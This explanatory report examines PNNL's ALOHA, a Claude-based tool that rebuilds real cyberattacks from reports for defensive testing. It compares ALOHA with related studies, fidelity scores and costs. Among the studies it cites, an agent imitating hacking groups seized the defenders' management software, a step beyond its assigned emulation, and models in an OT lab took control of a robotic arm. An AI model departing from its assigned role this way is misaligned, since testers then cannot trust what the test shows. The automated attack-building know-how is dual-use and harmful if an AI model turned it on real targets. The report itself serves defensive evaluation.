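Willis told SIGNAL Media that the team wants to build an attack around a patch "to understand if the remediation worked". Truong added that they want to know whether an attacker could bypass the patch in a way its makers did not consider. Willis also raised the possibility that ALOHA could produce the remedy itself. As of early December 2026, PNNL had not published any results from this work.

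The plan builds on the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, from 2023 to 2025. Teams built automated systems that used language models and other tools to find and patch flaws in widely used open-source software. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) explain in *SoK* that the ways to earn points included submitting a proof of vulnerability, which is an input that makes a program behave abnormally, such as by crashing. A patch earned more points, but it had to remove the flaw and leave the program working properly.

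A crash proves that a flaw exists, but it does not show what an intruder could do with it. Willis told Axios that the team wants ALOHA to turn proofs of vulnerability into proofs of concept, which are working demonstrations of an attack. A company could use a demonstration to judge how severe a flaw is and then to test the patch. It would have to run the demonstration on the unpatched software first, because a faulty reconstruction of the attack would fail with or without the patch. If the demonstration works before the patch and fails afterward, the patch has probably stopped the attack.

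Even a demonstration that works may cover only one way of reaching the flaw. In the competition's final round, the organisers checked each patch against the proofs that all the teams had found. They made this change to be fair to systems that were good at patching but poor at finding flaws, but it also made the test of a patch stricter. Answering Truong's question about ways around a patch would require a similar approach, with ALOHA trying several attacks on the same flaw.

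The competition showed that automated patching can work. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the finalists' systems found 54 of the 63 flaws the organisers had planted and patched 43 of them. DARPA describes this as patching 68% of the flaws identified, but 43 is 68% of all 63 planted flaws and 80% of the 54 found. The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the teams found another 83 in more than 30 projects during follow-up work that ended in March 2026.

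None of those figures measures ALOHA, which attacks running machines on a network. The competition systems examined the source code of C and Java programs. After the competition, the teams had to modify their systems to handle real flaws and a wider range of inputs, and one team built a new system for medical devices. PNNL's team may need to make similar changes, especially for infrastructure. The bottling company can probably try a patch on a spare office computer before installing it everywhere, but for a controller on the filling line it would first need a copy realistic enough to trust.

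## The water treatment plant test and the claimed time savings

Most press coverage of ALOHA's speed is based on the summer 2025 test at the model water treatment plant, where the attack had more than 100 steps. The published accounts all give a figure of three hours but differ on what it covers.

### The model plant

Real water plants run continuously, so their operators cannot easily rehearse an attack on them. PNNL and CISA developed CELR to address this problem. According to PNNL's *Control Environment Laboratory Resource*, the engineers build scaled-down physical processes, fit them with the control hardware and software used in real infrastructure, and connect them to a model of the owner's office network. An intruder can therefore start at an office computer and work towards a pump. PNNL studied real sites and worked with industry partners to check the models' accuracy.

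Besides the water treatment plant, CELR has models of a dam, a port, a freight rail yard and a wastewater treatment plant. Much of the water treatment model is physical, though Anthropic calls it a simulation. PNNL lists real pumps, valves, tanks and sensors, with a reservoir at one end and a distribution tower at the other. The model also includes programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that operate such equipment. It imitates disinfection, using air instead of ozone and LEDs instead of ultraviolet lamps.

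An attacker who reaches the controllers can cause some of the failures that would worry a real operator, such as a tank overflowing, the treatment going wrong, or operators losing track of what their plant is doing. But the model represents only one plant. PNNL, citing CISA, counts more than 153,000 public drinking water systems in the United States that face a growing risk of cyberattack, and the result may not carry over to a small town's ageing equipment.

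CELR is mainly used for training. According to PNNL (2024), staff invent a company for the sessions, give it an organisation chart and build it a network of real computers. An outside group, such as a team from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, writes a sequence of attacks. A red team carries them out while the trainees, or blue team, try to work out what is happening and report to the imaginary company's managers. PNNL ran four of these sessions for industry professionals in 2024 and planned a fifth. Government analysts also train there. Idaho National Laboratory and MITRE are also partners in CELR.

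Tina Ellis, a cybersecurity analyst at PNNL, took part in two water plant exercises. When her team logged on, they found a ransom demand on their screens. If the red team gets far enough in such an exercise, the water levels change, or the green lights that represent ultraviolet lamps flicker and go out. Thomas Edgar, who leads PNNL's work on CELR, said trainees win by documenting as much of the attack as they can. Afterwards, Ellis and her colleagues could ask the red team how it had got in and avoided their defences.

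People write the attack scripts for these exercises, and ALOHA is meant to automate much the same work. PNNL's estimate of "weeks" may come from its experience with CELR scripts, but PNNL has not explained where it got the figure.

### What happened in the three hours

Neither PNNL nor Anthropic has named the attack. The only publicly described part is the failed step on a Windows computer and how ALOHA worked around it. No published account mentions ALOHA stopping a pump or overflowing a tank. The choice of a water plant does not prove that the attack reached the plant's physical equipment, though it may have.

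The accounts also attach the three hours to different jobs:

| Account | What took three hours | What used to take weeks |
|---|---|---|
| PNNL | Defending against an attack of more than 100 steps | Reconstructing such an attack |
| Anthropic | Reconstructing the attack | Reconstructing the attack |
| SIGNAL Media | Completing attack sequences of more than 100 steps | Replicating an attack |

PNNL's version compares two different jobs, because rebuilding an attack is only the first part of defending against it. If ALOHA and the researchers also tested and repaired the defences in those three hours, the saving was larger than PNNL's comparison suggests. More likely, PNNL used "defending" loosely. Anthropic says only that the reconstruction took three hours, and calls the figure PNNL's estimate.

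SIGNAL Media's wording could mean that the three hours began only once the attack was ready to run. It also uses the plural "sequences", so ALOHA may have completed more than one attack in that time. However, the magazine drew on PNNL's release for this part of its article and may have just rephrased it.

The differences would matter to the bottling company. If Anthropic is right, the company could give ALOHA a report at 9 a.m. and have a runnable attack by noon, but would still have to make the repairs. If PNNL's wording is accurate, the repairs would also be finished by noon. If the three hours covered only running the attack, someone would have had to prepare it beforehand, which is the part that takes people weeks.

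Anthropic's reading is the safest of the three because it matches PNNL's own comparison with reconstruction, but it doesn't establish when the three hours began. Before the test, the researchers had built tools for Claude and prepared at least one file for the attack. It would be reasonable to exclude the time spent building a general tool, since they could reuse it in later tests. It would be less reasonable to exclude the time spent making a file specifically for this attack, because a person rebuilding the attack by hand would have to make it too, and the "weeks" presumably include that work.

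PNNL's release also opens with the bolder claim that generative AI performs complex operations "in minutes instead of weeks". Most readers would take that to mean less than an hour, although three hours is technically 180 minutes. PNNL may have had shorter attacks in mind, but it gives no example of an operation that went from weeks to minutes, so the three-hour figure is the better one to quote.

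### How large the saving might be

The attack took 180 minutes and had more than 100 steps, so each step took slightly less than 1.8 minutes on average.

Turning "weeks" into a ratio requires an assumption, because PNNL does not define the word. Suppose it means two to four 40-hour weeks of one person's work. That assumption is for illustration only and does not come from PNNL or Anthropic. The manual job would then take 80 to 160 hours, and ALOHA would be about 27 to 53 times as fast. Other readings of "weeks" give very different answers:

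| Assumed meaning of "weeks" | Hours by hand | Hours by hand for each hour with ALOHA |
|---|---|---|
| One person working two to four 40-hour weeks | 80 to 160 | 27 to 53 |
| Three people working two to four 40-hour weeks | 240 to 480 | 80 to 160 |
| Two to four weeks on the calendar, counting nights and weekends | 336 to 672 | 112 to 224 |

The ratio is just as sensitive to any work not counted in the three hours. If someone also spent two eight-hour days preparing files and checking the result, the job would take 19 hours with ALOHA. That would be four to eight times as fast as one person working for two to four weeks, which is still a useful saving but a much less striking one.

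Truong said ALOHA is faster because it might need only a millisecond for a small action that takes a person several minutes. This can't explain the result at the water plant. At a millisecond each, 100 steps would take a tenth of a second, but ALOHA needed three hours. The rest of the time presumably went to Claude writing its next action, programs running on the test machines, and retries.

At five minutes each, 100 steps would take a person a little over eight hours, or about one working day. If the work takes a person weeks, most of that time must go to reading the report, choosing and adapting tools, and finding out why a step failed. If ALOHA saves as much time as PNNL says, it does so mainly by shortening that work. The bottling company would save the most time when it first rebuilt an attack. For later runs of an attack that already works, an ordinary Caldera script might be just as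 quick.

### The Conti playbook

The second example Willis gave SIGNAL Media involved Conti, ransomware first used by the Russia-based criminal group Wizard Spider. Conti encrypts a victim's data, spreads across the network and hides its presence. The leaked ransomware manual mentioned earlier was Wizard Spider's playbook.

According to Willis, a person working through the playbook at the time needed about 20 to 30 days to build all the TTPs and make sure they worked. He said ALOHA does it "in a matter of an hour". If those were eight-hour working days, ALOHA would be roughly 160 to 240 times as fast. That is several times the speedup at the water plant, if the time there is also counted as one person's working hours.

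The two jobs differ enough to explain some of the gap. A criminal's playbook contains instructions, including commands, whereas an investigator's report describes what happened to one victim, so the tester has to work out how it was done. At the water plant, ALOHA also had to get a long chain of steps to work in order, so one failure could stop the whole attack, which isn't true of a collection of separate techniques.

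Willis's comparison has its own weaknesses. The 20 to 30 days included checking that everything worked, and he did not say clearly whether ALOHA's hour did too. He was recalling one person's effort from years earlier, and PNNL has not published a log of ALOHA processing the playbook. The playbook had also been public for years, so Claude's training data may have included it or articles about it. The training data would not cover an attack from last week, and defenders most need to save time on new attacks.

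The wrong commands that Willis proposed to use as the gang's signature would identify the gang only if its members copied them from the playbook onto victims' networks. SIGNAL Media attributes at least some of the playbook's errors to its English translation, and the gang worked from the original, so the translator's mistakes would not appear on a victim's network. Before writing an alarm for a wrong command, the bottling company would need to find the same error in the original text or in the records of a real attack.

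### What PNNL did not publish

PNNL has not published a timed comparison between ALOHA and people. A fair test would give ALOHA and experienced testers the same report and the same test network. It would time each from receiving the report until an independent reviewer agreed that the attack worked. CELR would suit this test, since outside teams already write attacks for it. The testers should be free to use AI. Every team that Willis met at the DEF CON finals used it, and PNNL's figure of "weeks" may describe a way of working that skilled people are already abandoning.

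The exact number of runs is also missing. There were several, and three hours could be the time of the fastest run, the average, or the time of the only run that finished. If ALOHA failed four times before a three-hour run succeeded, the researchers waited more than three hours for a working attack.

PNNL has not reported a failure rate either, and even rare failures matter in a long attack. If every step had to work, and each had an independent 99% chance of working, an attack of 100 steps would finish only about 37% of the time. If ALOHA could retry each failed step once, with the same 99% chance, the attack would finish about 99% of the time. The 99% chance per step is invented, and real failures tend to come in groups, for instance when a network connection drops. Still, the example shows why the retry feature could matter more to the total time than the speed of any one step.

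PNNL says its researchers used ALOHA to strengthen the plant's defences, but it has not said what they changed, how many of the 100 or more steps worked beforehand, or how many the new defences stopped. These are the most important missing details. The three hours measure how quickly ALOHA worked, but a plant operator would also want to know whether the plant was safer afterwards.

### Newer models in an isolated factory network

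Results from October 2026 make it more plausible that an AI system could complete a long attack on industrial equipment in hours. Booz Allen, a US consultancy, let AI models attack an isolated OT laboratory in Chantilly, Virginia. The laboratory imitated a factory, with hundreds of office and industrial devices, real controllers, sensors, a motor drive and a robotic arm. *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the models achieved all eight objectives. In the last test, a model found the robotic arm, took control of it and moved it.

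The operators told the models which parts of the network were in scope and gave them no engineering documents or guidance on industrial equipment. One run took just over 16 minutes to get from the outer edge of the network to the zone containing the controllers. The models had to wait for a person's approval before doing anything physical. PNNL has not said whether ALOHA had a similar rule at the water plant.

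The 16 minutes and ALOHA's three hours measure different work, so they don't show that AI had become eleven times as fast. The 16 minutes covered one part of one attack, and the accounts differ on where that part ended. Pogorelec says the model acted inside the control zone, while Townsend (2026), in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, says it reached the control network. The models also looked for any route to a goal, as a penetration tester would, whereas ALOHA is supposed to reproduce an attack that somebody has already described, including steps that a model free to take any route can skip.

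The models achieved all eight objectives, but some of their attempts failed. Firewalls, barriers between parts of the network, and security software on individual machines slowed them down or flagged unusual activity. One controller at first rejected a stop command, and in one run a local setting prevented the models from starting a motor remotely. The models often found another way. Delays could still help the bottling company if someone were watching the alerts, but a 16-minute attack leaves that person little time to act.

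Pogorelec writes that the models mostly did what a skilled engineer could have done, but did in a single run what would take several specialists days. Like PNNL's similar claim, this rests on a general estimate of how long people take. Booz Allen also has a commercial interest in the subject. Its *OT Cybersecurity for Business* advertises more than 500 security assessments of industrial systems, and alarming results could bring in more clients.

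Another security company, Frenos, did measure success rates. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Frenos asked ten AI models to plan attacks on industrial systems and recorded 2,520 attempts at a complete plan. Three models succeeded about 90% of the time. Three others that the researchers also considered frontier models succeeded 18% to 32% of the time, and the best US model with freely downloadable weights succeeded 5% of the time. Frenos did not name the models. It tested only planning, so a successful plan might still have failed on a real network, and its co-founder Harry Thomas said that a more capable scaffold could have improved the scores.

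A spread that wide suggests ALOHA's performance could depend heavily on which model it uses. More capable models than Claude Sonnet 4 already existed when PNNL announced the water plant result, and a newer model might finish the same attack faster or with fewer failures. PNNL could test this by repeating the attack at CELR with the same written description and starting defences, but as of early December 2026 it had not published a repeat.

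## Checking that a rebuilt attack matches the original

A rebuilt attack is useful to a defender only if it behaves like the attack in the report. The bottling company's rebuilt attack might run without errors but leave out half of what the gang did. The company would then have tested its defences against a weaker attack without realising it.

Anyone checking a rebuilt attack has to answer three separate questions:

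- Does each step run?
- Does the whole attack match the report?
- Can the defenders repeat the same test?

PNNL has not published scores for ALOHA on any of these. The closest substitute is Choi and colleagues' system, which also connects a language model to Caldera. Its scores don't apply to ALOHA, because the scaffold, models and test network are all different, but they show how an attack can do well on one question and badly on another.

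### How Choi and colleagues ran their test

South Korea's internet security agency published the eleven reports between 2020 and 2024, and each covers a real break-in. The attackers' aims ranged from ransomware to spying on one person's daily life. Choi and colleagues gave every report to four models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 Fast. A language model's output can vary for the same input, so they ran each model on each report five times, for 220 runs in all, and averaged the results.

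The test network had three Windows machines with no connection to the internet: one that outsiders could reach, one internal computer, and a server that managed the network's accounts. Five of the eleven attacks used only the first machine. In at least one case, the network description the model received also listed attack tools the researchers had prepared.

The researchers switched off the security software so that the scores would reflect the quality of the rebuilt attacks. This suited their purpose, but the results provide no evidence about detection, because no step had to get past an antivirus program and nobody counted alerts. The machines passed about 91% of the checks on an official security checklist, but the failed checks included antivirus on the server and firewalls on the other two machines.

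### How many steps ran

Attacks rebuilt with Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an average of 27.3 steps. On the first attempt, 69.63% of the steps ran. After up to three rounds of repairs, 84.22% ran, or about 23 steps out of 27. Repairs raised the share of steps that ran by 15 to 17 percentage points for all four models.

The benefit varied much more between reports. Repairs raised the success rate by 34 points for one ransomware report, largely because the same kind of fix corrected a small formatting mistake behind many of the failures. They raised it by only 3 points for an attack on a central management system.

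A step may run without performing the real action, because the system instructs the model to insert a stand-in when that action is impossible on the test network. Choi and colleagues don't report how many of the successful steps were stand-ins. If the bottling company's rebuilt attack only simulated copying the payroll files, the monitoring software would have nothing to detect, and the staff might waste a day trying to fix an alarm that works.

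The paper's separate table of repairs doesn't fit these averages. It lists 476 failures with Claude Sonnet 4.5, of which the system repaired 156, or about 33%. But the averages imply a repair rate of about 48%, since 30.37% of steps failed at first and repairs fixed 14.59% of all steps. Multiplying out the results for each report gives about 472 failures over the five runs, close to the table's total, but about 232 repairs. Perhaps the table leaves out steps that began to work only because the system had fixed an earlier one, but the paper doesn't explain the difference. The success rates before and after repair are therefore safer to quote.

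### Precision, recall and F1

To compare a rebuilt attack with its report, Choi and colleagues listed the ATT&CK techniques in each and calculated three scores:

- **Precision** is the share of techniques in the rebuilt attack that also appear in the report. Low precision means the rebuilt attack contains things the report does not mention.
- **Recall** is the share of techniques in the report that also appear in the rebuilt attack. Low recall means the rebuilt attack leaves things out.
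- **F1** combines the two into one number: 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). It is low if either of them is low.

One of the reports describes a break-in that began with targeted phishing emails. The rebuilt attack and the report had 19 techniques in common. Another 2 appeared only in the rebuilt attack, and 35 appeared only in the report. The scores are:

- Precision: 19 ÷ (19 + 2) = 19 ÷ 21 = 0.90
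- Recall: 19 ÷ (19 + 35) = 19 ÷ 54 = 0.35
- F1: (2 × 19) ÷ (21 + 54) = 38 ÷ 75 = 0.51

Almost everything this rebuilt attack did came from the report, but it left out nearly two-thirds of the report's techniques. Averaged over five runs, 96% of the steps for this report worked after repairs, the highest figure for any of the eleven reports. For the report with the lowest figure, 69%, the rebuilt attack included 60% of the report's techniques. Ranking these two attacks by the share of steps that worked would therefore put the less complete one first.

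The models showed the same pattern. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest share of working steps (87.86%) but the lowest F1 score (42.58%). Its attacks averaged 13.3 steps, about half as many as Claude Sonnet 4.5's, so they had fewer steps that could fail but also tested less.

Across the eleven reports, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 73.95% precision, 52.48% recall and 60.50% F1. The rebuilt attacks missed nearly half of the techniques, but every one successfully ran the step that achieved its final goal, stealing or encrypting the data.

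A shortcut that would be fine for an attacker can make a rebuilt attack less useful to a defender. Suppose the gang that hit the other bottler spent two days moving between computers before it touched the payroll files, but the rebuilt attack goes straight to the files. The forty-person company would not find out whether its alarms could have caught the gang during those two days, when there was still time to stop it.

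Some techniques were scored as missing even though the attack included them, because Claude sometimes merged two techniques into one step and labelled it with only one of them. For example, it created a Windows service and started it in a single step, and the scoring counted starting the service as an omission. Recall therefore understates what the attack did. Claude did leave out other techniques. The attack built from the phishing report lacked the search for passwords stored in files, which is how an intruder would find the forgotten settings file on the bottler's server.

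### The comparison with AURORA

In *From Sands to Mansions*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) presented AURORA, an earlier system that also turns attack reports into runnable attacks. They wanted to give researchers up-to-date attack data because many studies still relied on old examples. Choi and colleagues ran their own system on ten of AURORA's reports and compared the results with the attacks AURORA's developers had released.

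| Average over ten reports | AURORA | Choi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Steps in the attack | 24.7 | 29.0 |
| Steps that ran before repairs | 60.72% | 32.90% |
| Steps that ran after repairs | no repair stage in this comparison | 65.17% |
| Recall | 23.85% | 34.71% |
| F1 | 26.07% | 30.57% |

AURORA picks its steps from a library of 5,555 actions that are known to work, whereas the newer system writes each command from scratch. This is why so many of the newer system's commands failed at first, and why repairing them mattered so much.

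The newer system's lead over AURORA is narrow. It had the higher F1 score on six of the ten reports, and AURORA had the higher score on the other four. After repairs, the newer system ran a larger share of its steps than AURORA did on five reports, a smaller share on four, and the same share on one. Part of the lead may come from the underlying models, since AURORA used OpenAI's o3 and the newer system used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

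The researchers also calculated F1 differently in this comparison. They used the average precision and recall, whereas the 60.50% for the Korean reports is an average of eleven separate F1 scores. Averaging the separate F1 scores for AURORA's ten reports gives 24.9% for AURORA and 28.4% for the newer system, which narrows the gap slightly.

By either calculation, the newer system scored about half as high on AURORA's reports as on the Korean ones. The Korean reports are more detailed, averaging 30,840 words against 5,561 for AURORA's full collection. One of the ten reports in the comparison names only five techniques. The newer system's attack for that report used 21, so even if it included all five, its precision could not have exceeded 5 ÷ 21, or 24%. When a report leaves out steps, the system has to fill them in, and every technique it adds counts as a mistake in the precision score. If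 PNNL publishes a fidelity score for ALOHA, the bottling company should ask which reports the score is based on.

### What the technique labels miss

These scores compare lists of techniques, but a technique can be carried out in many ways. *Graph-Based Structural Evaluation of LLM-Translated Adversary Emulation Procedures* (Elmisery, 2026) examined a 29-step ransomware plan that a language model had converted from Windows to Linux. The techniques and tactics matched the Windows version perfectly. The kinds of records that the steps leave for monitoring software scored 0.897 out of 1 for similarity, because three steps differed.

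But the converted plan scored 0.43 for technical realism, against a required 0.990, and its best overall score was 0.674, below the 0.80 needed for use. Elmisery warns that a model may rename the tools but keep the logic of the original system. These results cover only one plan, and the required scores come from Elmisery's own method. Still, ALOHA is supposed to adapt attacks to particular platforms, so it could make the same kind of mistake, and comparing labels would not reveal it.

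There may also be no single correct version to compare with. *The Procedural Semantics Gap in ATT&CK-in-STIX* (Ferraz, Sonaglio and colleagues, 2025) examines the machine-readable form of ATT&CK, which security teams use to share information about attackers. This format records which techniques an attacker used but generally omits their order, what each one depended on and the settings used, so several different runnable attacks could fit the same record.

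To rebuild attacks from this data, Ferraz and colleagues had to supply the missing details. They documented each addition so that readers could tell it apart from what the source contained. They also ran eight ready-made attacks in Caldera, and all eight finished, with 109 successful steps in total. The researchers caution that this does not show the public data was complete, because people had already filled in the gaps. With the same kind of record, an analyst at the bottling company who saw an alarm fail at step 12 could check whether that step came from the report or from Claude.

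A list of techniques also leaves out timing, which is part of fidelity. Damodaran and Rowe (2025) point out in *Automated Repeatable Adversary Threat Emulation with Effects Language (EL)* that a real attack may last days, weeks or months, so a faithful emulation should be able to pause between steps. At the water treatment plant, ALOHA spent three hours on more than 100 steps. Monitoring software that links suspicious events within a day might connect all those steps, but it could miss an intruder who waits a week between them.

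### When the agent improvises

PNNL describes ALOHA as an adaptive agent, and adapting got it past the failed tool at the water plant. But each time ALOHA replaces one of the attacker's methods with its own, the test becomes less like the original attack. The defenders learn whether they can stop Claude's method but may learn nothing about the attacker's. Even a helpful correction, such as fixing the errors in the Conti playbook, can have this effect.

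A study from June 2026 shows how far an agent can drift. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to imitate five hacking groups linked to Russia, China and North Korea, basing the instructions on ATT&CK's profiles of the groups. Each imitation attacked two practice networks, one modelled on a company and the other on two organisations in a military exercise, while an AI defender tried to stop it. They then repeated every attack with a different defender, making 20 experiments.

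All ten attacks in the company network succeeded. Precision, the share of an imitation's techniques that appear in the real group's profile, ranged from 55% to 80%. But in eight of the ten attacks, Claude took over the defenders' own software for managing computers and used it to control the network, which is not in any of the five profiles. All five imitations also lacked some habits of real groups, including getting in through targeted phishing emails and using custom-made malware.

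An agent can score reasonably well on precision and still act more like itself than like the group it is imitating. Part of the 55% to 80% scores may come from techniques that many groups share, since all five imitations opened with the same three techniques. Scoring each attack against the other four groups' profiles would show how much difference the instructions made. Most of the researchers work for the company that makes the attack software or the one that supplied the networks, so they have an interest in impressive results, but they also report drift that makes the imitations look less convincing.

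Supporters of adaptive agents can reply that real attackers adapt too. Damodaran and Rowe of MITRE argue that an emulator has to react to changes in the system it is attacking, including changes the defenders make. If the bottler's staff lock one folder, the gang will keep attacking, so a script that stops there would make the company look safer than it is.

This is a good reason to let ALOHA try another way in, but it doesn't justify every choice ALOHA might make. The gang would fall back on tools it owns and methods its members know, whereas Claude draws on everything it learned in training. The five imitations suggest that Claude tends to use the same methods whichever group it is imitating. An unrestricted retry therefore tests what a capable intruder could do next, which is closer to penetration testing than to imitating the gang.

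The bottling company could get both kinds of evidence by running the attack twice. In the strict run, ALOHA would use only the methods in the report, and the analyst would mark any step that failed. In the adaptive run, it could improvise, and the analyst would list every substitution. As a middle option, the company could allow substitutions only from the gang's known techniques. Hackländer-Jansen and colleagues designed their Caldera planner, Bounty Hunter, to accept such restrictions. PNNL has not announced whether ALOHA accepts them.

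### Running the same test again

For Damodaran and Rowe, repeating a test means reproducing the attacker's actions, their order and the state of the system as closely as possible. Even a fixed plan can unfold differently between runs, because a step may take longer or somebody may change a setting partway through. Ferraz and colleagues deal with one source of variation by rebuilding the test machines whenever they repeat an attack.

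Bounty Hunter removes another source of variation because it contains no language model and, by default, always takes the available action with the highest expected reward. Given the same starting conditions and results, it makes the same choices. A user who wants variety, for example to train staff who have already seen the attack, can switch on random selection. In 1,000 runs with this setting, it produced 999 different sequences, from 4 to 57 actions long. When the researchers made the reward for reaching the goal ten times larger, the number of different sequences fell to 628 and the longest had 12 actions. To repeat one of these sequences, a user can fix the starting point of the random selection, called a seed.

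A language model offers less control. In the worked example above, recall was 0.35, but it averaged 0.42 over five runs on the same report, so other runs must have covered more. A company that rebuilt the attack from the report before every test could end up comparing two different attacks.

Choi and colleagues' system largely avoids this problem because it saves the working attack as ordinary Caldera files. Caldera can then rerun the saved steps without the model rewriting them. According to Axios, the analyst can also replay an attack in ALOHA, but it is unclear whether ALOHA repeats the saved steps or starts again from the written description. If it starts again, the bottling company might restrict access to a folder and then see ALOHA avoid that folder for unrelated reasons.

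If the attack varies between runs, the company needs several runs before and after each repair. For example, if the attack reaches its goal in 80% of runs against unchanged defences (an invented figure), one failure after a repair means little, because one run in five fails anyway. Three failures in a row would be much better evidence that the repair had worked, because they would happen by chance less than 1% of the time if the runs are independent.

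The analyst can use ALOHA's log to compare runs. Damodaran and Rowe recommend that such logs record the time, command, machine and outcome of each step.

### Testing the criticisms of language models

In results from 2026, Claude broke into the practice company network in all ten attempts, the attacks rebuilt from all eleven Korean reports reached their goals, and the models in Booz Allen's factory laboratory achieved every objective. These results contradict Hackländer-Jansen and colleagues' argument that language models generally struggle to plan attacks with many steps and so cannot emulate them fully on their own.

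All ten attacks on the practice military network failed, but Balassone and colleagues attribute this to barriers between the network's parts. In their earlier work, an AI attacker with no opponent needed about 48 hours in total to take over the same network. In these experiments, the attacker had about five and a half hours. A weak planner might also fail there, so the result does not settle how well Claude plans.

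The criticism that models lose track of what each action requires is better supported. In the Korean tests, 117 of the 476 failures involved missing permissions, an earlier failure or a similar unmet requirement, and the system repaired only 32 of them. Some of these may have been refusals that no planner could have predicted, but there are too many to dismiss.

Models still make things up, though less often than the criticism might suggest. About 5% of the steps Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote had a technique number that did not exist in the version of ATT&CK the researchers used. It also sometimes used the wrong file location, even though the network description gave the right one. An analyst could catch the false technique numbers automatically, but a step that fails because of a wrong location might look like a successful defence.

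The new evidence fits the complaint that models favour guessing passwords by brute force. All five of Claude's imitations did this, whichever group they were imitating, and some made more than 50,000 attempts in the military network. This is a serious fault in an emulation, because so many failed logins will set off alarms that a quieter attacker would never trigger. A planner without a language model can also depart from its source. Bounty Hunter's main demonstration began with password guessing, which its developers chose to replace the phishing email that started the original campaign.

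Other limits make Bounty Hunter only a partial alternative to ALOHA. It does not read attack reports, and someone has to define what each new action requires and produces. For the main demonstration, the researchers added 22 of their own actions to Caldera's library. They also had to turn off the antivirus software, because common products block Caldera's standard programs.

Neither the Korean tests nor the imitation experiments measured whether models rely on outdated knowledge. The newest Korean report dates from 2024, so the training data for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, may have included descriptions of some of the attacks, as well as the Conti playbook. A better test would use a report on an attack that happened after the model's training ended.

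## What a small IT team would save and still need

ALOHA's developers think small organisations would benefit most from it. Willis told IT Brew that with ALOHA "a single IT person could do adversary emulation". Truong expects teams of any size to find it useful, "but particularly small". Axios reported that ALOHA makes adversary emulation easier for organisations without the budget or expertise to run traditional emulation tools.

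Turner, the Protiviti consultant, agrees that smaller teams have historically been unable to afford a full emulation programme. He sees particular value for manufacturers and energy companies, because ALOHA can tailor an attack to their networks, hardware and control systems. But he wrote only that such a platform "has the potential" to help, which is an opinion, not a test result.

Nobody has published a trial in which an ordinary IT worker used ALOHA. In the public accounts, the researchers who built it run it themselves, and they told IT Brew they were still working on making it easier to use. Whether one person could do adversary emulation with ALOHA also depends on what the term includes. One person could plausibly use it to launch a rebuilt attack, but using the result to improve defences takes several things that ALOHA does not supply.

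### The price of doing it without ALOHA

IT Brew, PNNL and SIGNAL Media all mention tens of thousands of dollars, but for different jobs. IT Brew uses the figure for professional penetration tests and red-team simulations, PNNL for rebuilding an attack and the environment around it, and SIGNAL Media for what some companies charge to replicate an attack. None cites a price quote or invoice.

When the bottling company hires a red team, it pays people to rebuild an attack, run it and explain what they found. ALOHA mainly replaces the rebuilding, so the company can't calculate its savings by subtracting ALOHA's running costs from a consultant's quote.

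### What the model costs

The language model is the easiest part to price. PNNL reported that ALOHA generated 1 million tokens in one test. Anthropic charged $15 per million output tokens for Claude Sonnet 4, so the tokens cost about $15 if Claude wrote them all, and less if PNNL's count included text that Claude read.

Anthropic charged another $3 per million tokens of input, and PNNL has not published how much input the test used. Input can add up quickly because Anthropic bills tool results as input, and a scaffold usually resends much of the earlier exchange with each new request, since the model does not retain it between requests. The input figures below are assumptions that show how much input could add to the bill.

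| What the bill includes | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output only | Not counted | 1 million | $15 |
| Four input tokens for each output token | 4 million | 1 million | $27 |
| 200 requests, each with 100,000 tokens of input | 20 million | 1 million | $75 |

Anthropic also offered a 90% discount on repeated input, which could bring the $60 input cost in the last row down towards $6.

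Choi and colleagues, who built a separate system that also turns reports into Caldera attacks, measured a much lower cost. It averaged $0.35 per report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had the same list price, and no report averaged more than $0.48. Their attacks were shorter, at about 27 steps.

Prices have changed since then. Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026), effective from 31 August, no longer lists Sonnet 4. A million output tokens cost $10 with Claude Sonnet 5, $25 with Opus 5 and $50 with Fable 5.1. A more capable model might need fewer attempts, so a higher price per token would not necessarily mean a larger bill.

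None of these figures covers the full cost of an exercise. In Choi and colleagues' test, the $0.35 excluded the three computers, the operator's time describing the network, and the researchers' time preparing what each attack needed, such as a web server or shared folders.

The saving is also hard to measure because there is no good figure for how long the manual work takes. Choi and colleagues found no earlier study of this kind of emulation that reported one. They divided six years by the 14 scenarios that ATT&CK Evaluations published and got about 5.1 months per scenario, but that is the average gap between publications, not the time spent building each scenario.

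### What the team still has to supply

ALOHA does most to reduce the labour of rebuilding the attack. It helps less with everything around that.

| What the team needs | How far ALOHA reduces the need |
|---|---|
| A good attack report | Not at all. Many reports are free, but someone has to choose a relevant one with enough detail. |
| A runnable version of the attack | A great deal, if PNNL's account is right. |
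| A safe copy of the company's systems | Not at all, as far as PNNL has made public. |
| Someone to read the results | Partly. ALOHA keeps a log and suggests defences, but a person has to judge both. |
| Time and money for repairs | Slightly. ALOHA can repeat the test after a repair, but people have to make and pay for the repair. |

Suppose, as an invented example, that the bottling company's IT worker costs it $60 an hour. The worker spends 40 hours building a copy of the network, 16 hours running the attack and reading the results, and 40 hours making repairs. Those 96 hours would cost $5,760. The model would add $75, about 1% of the $5,835 total. Even a model bill ten times as large would be less than an eighth of the new total.

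The company would also have to make the repairs after a professional exercise, so a fair comparison leaves them out. The remaining 56 hours and the model would cost $3,435, far less than the tens of thousands of dollars for a professional exercise. A second attack would cost even less because the worker could update and reuse the copy. Spare equipment, such as a controller for the filling line, would add to the cost.

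The saving depends on the worker being able to do the job, which includes recognizing whether a step failed because it was blocked or because it was faulty. A consultant would probably be better at this than an IT generalist. The 56 hours are also seven working days, and the bottling company has only two people to run its IT.

### Small water utilities

Small American water utilities are a hard test of the claim because many have no IT person. According to the Congressional Research Service's *July 2026 Water System Cyber Incidents* (2026), the United States has about 49,500 community water systems, which serve the same homes year-round. The government classes 81% of them, or roughly 40,000, as small, meaning they serve 3,300 people or fewer. Together, the small systems supply 7% of the people who rely on community systems, on average fewer than 600 people each.

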